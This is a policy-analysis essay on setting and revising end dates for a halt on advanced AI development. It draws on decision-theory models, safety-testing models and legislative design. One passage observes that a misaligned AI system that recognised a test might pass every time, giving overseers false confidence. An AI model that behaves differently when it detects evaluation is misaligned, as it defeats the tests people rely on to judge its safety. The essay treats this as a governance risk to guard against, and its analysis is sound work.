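Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds the same dependence in a detailed model of a regulated AI company. The regulator promises to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to delay any new capability by no more than 12 months. It needs both promises to hold at every rate of safety progress it can't rule out. In Gan's example, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Cutting the danger that far takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Since development can last no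 more than 30 months, safety research has to be at least 57% as productive as assumed.

If the true figure might be lower, no policy can guarantee both promises. At a somewhat higher minimum productivity, Gan finds a policy that keeps both and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Those numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. An end date meant to work in every plausible case likewise needs a defensible lower limit on k.

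### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts from a much longer list of cases, with a computer generating hundreds to millions of possible futures. Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, a research organisation, for problems where the parties cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts propose a strategy with small regret in most of the futures, search for ones in which it fails badly, revise it, and repeat. They aim for a strategy that does reasonably well in almost all of the futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

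They tested the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. One strategy, a slight increase in the rate at which economies become cleaner, did well in three scenarios that another group had published. A wider search found futures in which growth outpaced the clean-up and the strategy failed badly. A crash programme worked in those futures but wasted money in others, where the problem would largely have solved itself. Each of the 16 fixed strategies failed in at least one future. Strategies that set targets and adjusted policy along the way did much better.

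An end date runs into the same difficulty, because no fixed date does well for everyone once the cases include different values as well as different facts. A five-year halt has a worst regret of 0.02 for people alive today, but on the impersonal view its regret reaches 0.30 if research cuts the risk by 2% a year. The best compromise is a halt of about 20 years, the length proposed in *A Narrow Path*, with worst regrets of 0.18 and 0.20. It is hardly robust, since it can lose up to a fifth of the possible chance of success on either view.

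In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise two philosophical objections to the method. One is that it may reintroduce probabilities implicitly. To say that a date does well in most futures, an analyst has to decide how to count futures, and counting them equally resembles giving them equal probability. If the analyst lists progress rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30%, most involve slow progress. A list of 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would favour different dates, though neither list is based on evidence.

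The other is that nobody has specified how small a regret has to be, and that choice largely determines the date. In the impersonal example with three rates of progress, no date keeps the worst regret below 0.03. A limit of 0.05 allows any halt from 59 to 72 years, and a limit of 0.10 allows any from 41 to 127 years.

Mogensen and Thorstad also defend accepting "good enough" results, using an analogy with voting. Suppose that a two-year halt is best in 40% of futures, nine years in 30% and ten years in 30%. If each future votes only for its best date, two years wins, although about a decade is best in most futures. If each future instead approves every date that is almost as good as its best, nine and ten years can both get 60%. This is a good reason to look for a range of acceptable dates before arguing about a single one, but someone must still decide how many votes each kind of future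 gets.

The most useful step in robust decision making is the last, which openly brings back probabilities. After finding the futures in which a strategy fails, Lempert and colleagues ask how likely those futures would have to be for another strategy to be better. Asking this is also the best answer to the problem of the permanent halt. If progress is 10% a year and only existing people count, a five-year halt is better than no halt unless it has more than about a 20% chance of becoming permanent. On the impersonal view, with the same rate of progress and a future without advanced AI half as good, a 50-year halt is better than a permanent one unless the chance that alignment can never become adequate is above 47%.

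Nobody has to forecast the year alignment will be solved to use these thresholds. People who can't agree whether the chance of a permanent halt is 2% or 10% can still agree that it is below 20%, and so accept the five-year halt. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, they at least know which disagreement affects the choice.

The economic analysis in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) supports the idea that policy should respond to new information. It considers a regulator who can't tell what a company knows about a dangerous technology. People learn about the danger partly by expanding the technology, which may be irreversible, and partly by waiting, which delays its benefits. The paper proves that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on expansion that changes as the regulator learns, gives the best guaranteed result whatever private information the company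 has. The cap is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly. A company that learns bad news may go slower than the cap, and in the model this never makes society worse off on average.

A halt with an end date is an extreme speed limit that allows no expansion until the date and sets no cap afterwards. It would match their solution only if nothing the regulator learned in the meantime could change the best path. Even with their result, the regulator still has to forecast. The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the company knows and wants, but the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous. If research might make the technology safer during the wait, the regulator also needs to know how quickly that is likely to happen.

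## Deciding what happens on the date and when to revisit it

By the end date, officials will know things they didn't know when they chose it. If the halt lapses automatically, that knowledge matters only if it persuades legislators to act in time. A law that lets officials decide later allows them to use what they learn, but people with no new evidence can also press them to move the date.

### The value of deciding later

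*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area when the damage can't be undone and the area's future value is uncertain. People who wait can still develop it later, but people who develop it now can't reverse that if they learn it was worth preserving. Economists call the value of what people learn by waiting "quasi-option value". According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and waiting teaches people something.

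Suppose that on the end date the best alignment method is equally likely to work or to fail and kill everyone, and that five more years of research would reveal which. Suppose too that, on the impersonal view, a future without advanced AI would be half as good as one with safe AI. Resuming immediately would then achieve an average of 50% of the value of the best outcome, as would a permanent halt. Waiting five years before choosing would achieve about 75%, because officials could resume if the method works and continue the halt if it doesn't.

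The same five years do not benefit people alive today if the only response to bad news is to give up on AI. Given Bostrom's lifespans and the current death rate, they could expect 700 more years of life if development resumed immediately and 695 if officials waited. But if researchers could fix the flaw in another five years, waiting would give them about 1,330. For existing people, most of the benefit comes from repairing the flaw after finding it.

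Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that going ahead at once can be right even when a project is irreversible and people could learn more by waiting, because the early benefits may be large enough. They add that the case for some development is stronger when people can learn only by developing, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site contains oil. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

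AI researchers can learn from testing their methods on existing models and on much more capable ones. A halt allows only the first kind of testing, so it has the most option value while researchers are still learning from existing models. Once they run out of things to learn from those models, the argument for keeping the choice open starts to favour small, controlled steps towards more capable ones.

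Learning how fast research reduces the risk does surprisingly little by itself to raise the chance of success. In the earlier example with a 50% starting risk, suppose that yearly cuts of 2%, 10% and 30% are equally likely. For existing people, with a 2.5% hazard, the best fixed date is between six and seven years away and gives a 63% chance of success. If officials discovered the true rate after two years and adjusted the date, the chance would rise only to 64%. On the impersonal view, with a 0.1% hazard, discovering the rate within 17 years raises the chance from 89% to 93%. The gains are small because the chance of success changes slowly around the best date. The OECD describes a similar finding about forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly.

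Officials therefore gain much more from finding out whether resuming would be a disaster than from fine-tuning the date.

### A policy that responds to tests

Bostrom models this kind of discovery during a pause between the arrival of AGI and its full deployment. The risk at the start of the pause is one of seven values (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%), which the developers consider equally likely. Safety work then lowers the true risk on the schedule described earlier, quickly for 1.3 years and more slowly afterwards.

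Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developers run a test. The system's chance of failing equals its current risk. After each result, the developers update their beliefs and decide whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards through time in steps of about 18 days.

On this schedule, the first test comes after about ten weeks and the second after seven months. The table shows what the developers should believe after the second test.

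| First two results | Chance of these results | Average remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 49% | 13% |
| Pass, fail | 11% | 43% |
| Fail, pass | 19% | 46% |
| Fail, fail | 21% | 56% |

The average risk after seven months would be 32% without tests, and developers would have to treat every system alike. Testing would let someone willing to accept a 20% risk launch a system that passed twice and keep working on one that didn't.

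Bostrom compares the best policy for developers who can test the system with the best fixed pause for developers who have the same initial uncertainty but no tests. The policy with tests always does better, sometimes because it leads to an earlier launch and sometimes because it lowers the risk at launch. It could hardly do worse, since developers can ignore the test results and launch on the date they would have chosen without them. The expected delay is usually a year or two, but longer if the system was very dangerous at the start.

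The measured gains look small, which Bostrom attributes partly to infrequent, insensitive tests. The third test comes about a year after the second, and later ones are two to four years apart. The tests are better at exposing a terrible system than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even a system that started at 80% risk has an 18% chance of passing both of the first two tests, when its risk is still 51%.

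Real tests could be less reliable than the model's. In the model, dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones, but a misaligned system that recognised a test might pass every time. Repeated passes would then make officials more confident without making anyone safer. The model also treats each test as an independent chance to catch the danger, while real tests may all miss the same problem.

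Bostrom's tests begin when AGI exists, but a halt that starts earlier forbids anyone to build it, so officials would have to rely on tests of weaker systems. They would need the results before the halt lapses, and they would need to be willing to act on them, which Bostrom considers crucial.

### Promising both safety and a deadline

A government might promise to keep the risk below some level, the delay below some length, or both. The regulator in Gan's model can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

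The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, companies would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The regulator caps the combined risk from three companies at about 4.8% a month and limits the delay to 12 months because a rival country would otherwise catch up.

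Without safety research, operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. (This is a rate, so it can be greater than 1.) The cap corresponds to a rate of 0.0492, so research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, which means halving it 5.8 times. If companies devote all their computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. If research is only 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the reduction would take all 30 months available, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If it is less productive than that, the regulator has to accept more risk or more delay.

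Even 0.57 may not be enough, since this calculation leaves no computing power for building the new models. Gan therefore considers a practical policy in which companies spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop the same models as before, a year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Companies can keep both promises under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy works.

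Under that plan, customers would receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If better evidence let the regulator rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough to keep the promises, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, including that a system of risk caps could lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a one-year pause and chose the productivity of safety research that would produce the same reduction. If half of the safety research done on early models stopped being useful for later ones, the plan would need a much higher productivity. It would also need a productivity above 0.69 if a halt stopped companies from adding chips, since the plan relies on rapid growth in computing power.

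Gan's regulator needs research to progress much faster than the rates used earlier. Making a model 57 times safer in 30 months requires cutting the danger by 80% a year. If research cuts it by only 10% a year, the same improvement takes about 40 years. Someone who expects progress that slow should not believe a government that promises both a strict safety standard and a short halt.

A government that has promised to limit both delay and risk has to say in advance which promise it will break if research is less productive than expected. In that case, a fixed end date keeps the limit on delay but exposes people to more risk, while a halt that ends when a condition is met keeps the limit on risk but makes people wait longer. In Gan's scenario, staying within the risk cap takes 12 months of delay at the assumed research productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

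A monthly cap also allows more total risk than it seems to. A risk of 4.8% a month compounds to 77% over 30 months, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. Gan's plan has a total risk of only 8% when productivity is 0.69, because its monthly risk stays well below the cap most of the time. A government that cares about total risk should limit it directly.

Reviews also need to happen early. Gan calculates that pausing for an extra month at the start of the 18 months greatly reduces the total risk, but that doing so after about month 16 increases it. By then the existing model is dangerous to operate, and little dangerous development remains. If a halt began today, officials would be dealing with weaker systems, but they could face the same problem if they let development resume and scheduled the next review too late.

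### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo is a cap that changes as the regulator learns, so the regulator doesn't have to choose one date for everything. Some side effects might appear only after years of wide use, so the regulator has to learn both from use and from waiting. A company that stays below the cap can still remain at a low level if bad news arrives.

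Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that this is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best guaranteed result. That means the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some. A fixed end date doesn't have this property. If researchers find a serious flaw a month before the halt ends, the government will want to break its promise to end it on time, and companies know this from the start. They might then try to influence the decision, for example by publishing only reassuring results in the months before a vote.

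*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit among the five principles that Amodei proposes for AI legislation. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. If the law fixed the waiting period at, say, 90 days, the limit would not be adaptive, so regulators would need the power to lengthen or shorten the period as they learned more.

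The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly and measure how far the technology has expanded. Because algorithms keep improving, a cap on computing power would have to fall over time just to hold capabilities steady.

### What happens if nobody acts

Many halts will reach a decision point when legislators are divided or busy with something else. The default then decides the outcome.

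| Design | If the government does nothing | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse unless renewed | The halt ends on the date | Ending too early |
| Continue unless ended | The halt stays in force | Ending too late |
| Short renewable term | The halt ends within a year or two | Ending too early, by accident or because opponents block a vote |
| Earliest and latest date | The halt ends on the latest date | Ending too late if alignment is easy, too early if it is very hard |
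| Staged relaxation | Development stays at the current stage, if each step needs approval | Ending too late, though a wrongly approved step can also be dangerous |

MIRI's draft agreement would set up a halt that continues unless someone ends it. It is meant to be easier to change than the whaling moratorium, which needs a three-quarters majority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a small governing council, initially consisting of the United States and China, that could change the limits on training while the agreement was in force. A small council should respond to evidence faster. But if both countries had to agree to every change, either one alone could keep the halt going.

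The right default depends partly on how the halt began and how far it reaches. Bostrom expects a moratorium designed by pragmatic officials to be easier to lift than one that results from a mass movement against AI, because the movement might make the idea of superintelligence unacceptable. A tightly enforced worldwide halt is especially likely to become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere else. If a single leading company pauses, the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. An end date is therefore most useful for keeping a global halt from becoming permanent. It also gives the restricted companies and countries some reassurance.

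A law could set an earliest date, before which nobody may lift the halt, and a latest date, on which it lapses. Between the two, officials would end the halt when the evidence was good enough. The window has to be very wide, though. If the time needed to solve alignment has a median of ten years and the spread of 1 used earlier, a window from year 5 to year 20 has only about an even chance of containing the right date. An 80% chance requires a window from about year 3 to year 36, and most governments would find it hard to commit to anything for that long.

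Staged relaxation replaces the single date with a series of steps, each allowing slightly more capable systems. It suits learning that requires development, because officials can study each new system before allowing the next. Carlsmith calls stopping all progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting", and expects green-lighting to be harder internationally. Inspectors don't need to know much about a company's methods to check that its data centre isn't training a large model. To judge whether a new model is safe, they might have to see its algorithms and other trade secrets, which rival countries won't want to share. Countries could put this problem off at first, but Carlsmith warns that it may soon become urgent if they can't hold a complete halt for long.

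Small steps aren't automatically safe either. If each of ten steps carries a 3% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 26%. In Gan's model, crossing the same range of capabilities more slowly doesn't reduce the danger of creating each new system, and it gives existing systems more time to do harm. The steps help only if people use the time between them to make the next system safer or to find out that they should stop.

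The danger of ending a halt also depends on how it ends. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, considers a ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve algorithms and build more chips. If governments lifted the ban because of protective measures that looked good but weren't sufficient, progress might be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had been no ban. Ending a halt in stages would reduce this danger by limiting how much of the accumulated computing power companies could use at once.

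### How often to vote

Short terms let officials use new evidence, but each renewal is a chance to end the halt by mistake. Suppose alignment will take twelve years and the halt has two-year terms. Legislators then have to renew it in years 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If each vote has a 10% chance of letting the halt lapse by mistake, the chance that it ends too early is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

| Chance of a mistaken lapse at each vote | Six-year terms (1 vote) | Two-year terms (5 votes) | One-year terms (11 votes) |
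|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 69% |

A single twelve-year term avoids all these votes, but it gives enforcement bodies, habits and interest groups more time to become entrenched. If the halt has a 1% chance of becoming permanent each year, the chance over twelve years is 11%. At 3% a year, it is 31%. The yearly chance would have to be 4.3% for the twelve-year total to equal the 41% chance of a mistaken lapse.

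But these errors are not equally bad. Suppose a mistaken lapse leads to catastrophe 30% of the time, so that the five votes together carry a 12% risk of catastrophe. If AI could reverse ageing, a permanent halt would be almost as bad as extinction for people alive today, so they should prefer the twelve-year term to the short terms only if it adds less than about 1.1% a year to the chance of permanence. On the impersonal view, if a future without advanced AI would be half as good, the threshold is about 2.3% a year. Nobody has good estimates of the chance of permanence or of a mistaken lapse, but people who disagree about the length of a term can at least compare their own estimates with the threshold.

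The 41% also assumes that the five votes are independent. The first renewal may well be the hardest, as it was for some of the temporary laws described earlier. If the chance of a lapse starts at 10% and halves with each vote, the chance of a lapse across all five votes falls to 18%. But a halt that legislators renew more and more easily is also becoming entrenched, and they may renew it just as easily after alignment is adequate.

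Short terms work better if alignment turns out to be easier than expected. If it takes only five years, the twelve-year term keeps the halt in place seven years too long. With two-year terms, legislators could end the halt in year 6. Even if they wrongly renewed it half the time, it would end in year 8 on average, only three years late.

Governments can keep frequent reviews and still make a mistaken lapse less likely. The law could extend the halt automatically for, say, 90 days if legislators failed to hold a vote. That would have covered the 2001 gap of several weeks in the American moratorium on internet taxes, though not the later thirteen-month gap. The extension shouldn't renew without a vote, or the halt would continue indefinitely by default.

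A more powerful protection is to have a missed renewal replace the halt with a strict speed limit instead of complete freedom. Suppose each missed renewal permits one small step with a 3% risk, and legislators restore the halt before companies take another. The five votes then carry a total risk of about 1.5% instead of 12%. This only works if governments keep the inspectors and chip records they need to enforce the speed limit, so the legal authority for both should not expire on the same day as the halt.

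### Signs that the date is wrong

Before the halt begins, officials can write down what they expect by certain dates. In the earlier example, with a 50% starting risk and progress of 10% a year, the risk should be about 30% after five years. The table shows what officials would do under the basic rule if the risk turned out to be higher or lower.

| Risk after five years | Progress it implies | Further halt for existing people (m = 2.5%) | Further halt on the impersonal view (m = 0.1%) |
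|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2% a year | None | 113 years |
| 30% | 10% a year | 4 years | 34 years |
| 11% | 30% a year | 1 year | 12 years |

Disappointing research can justify either extending the halt or ending it, depending on whose interests count. If the law only requires officials to "review progress" after five years, they may have to settle this disagreement at the deadline, which is a bad time to do it.

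Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 45% from 30%, so officials will have to watch for cruder signs. The date is probably too early if researchers keep missing planted flaws, if methods that work on one model fail on a slightly stronger one, or if companies never devote the promised resources to safety. The date may be too late if good methods pass demanding tests on one model after another, and if further research on existing models produces few findings that affect the decision to resume.

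Developments outside alignment research could also justify changing the date. A treatment that slowed ageing would justify a later date, while a growing danger from engineered pandemics would favour an earlier one, provided that advanced AI could help prevent them. Evidence of a large secret project would mean that the halt was delaying AI less than it seemed to. Officials would then have to improve enforcement or set an earlier date, since an ineffective halt might hold back only the more careful developers.

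Several years without a catastrophe are not evidence that the halt was unnecessary, because more capable systems can't cause harm while nobody builds them, whether or not they would have been dangerous. Some voters will still conclude that the advocates of the halt "cried wolf", which *We’re Not Ready* describes as one way a pause could end.

Political pressure can move the date in either direction without any new evidence. One warning sign is a restriction that stays the same while the reasons given for it change, as happened with GM crops in Switzerland. Another is a proposal for a new date just before important results are due. Selective evidence is also a danger. If a dangerous system has a 20% chance of passing any one test and ten laboratories test it independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one reports a pass, which a lobbyist for resuming can then quote. Opponents of resuming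 can do the same with a single failure by a safe system.

Officials can make this harder by deciding in advance which tests will count and publishing all the results, preferably from assessors with no stake in the outcome, before the vote. They can also require anyone who proposes a new date to say what has changed: the estimated risk, the rate of progress, the background hazard or the level of risk society should accept. Someone who wants to add five years but can't name a change in any of these is probably responding to pressure.

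Voters are entitled to change their minds about how much risk is acceptable or how much future generations should count. A newly elected government could reasonably move the date for that reason, even if researchers had learned nothing new. But it should present the move as a change in values, because people will have less reason to trust the next safety assessment if it claims that the science has changed.
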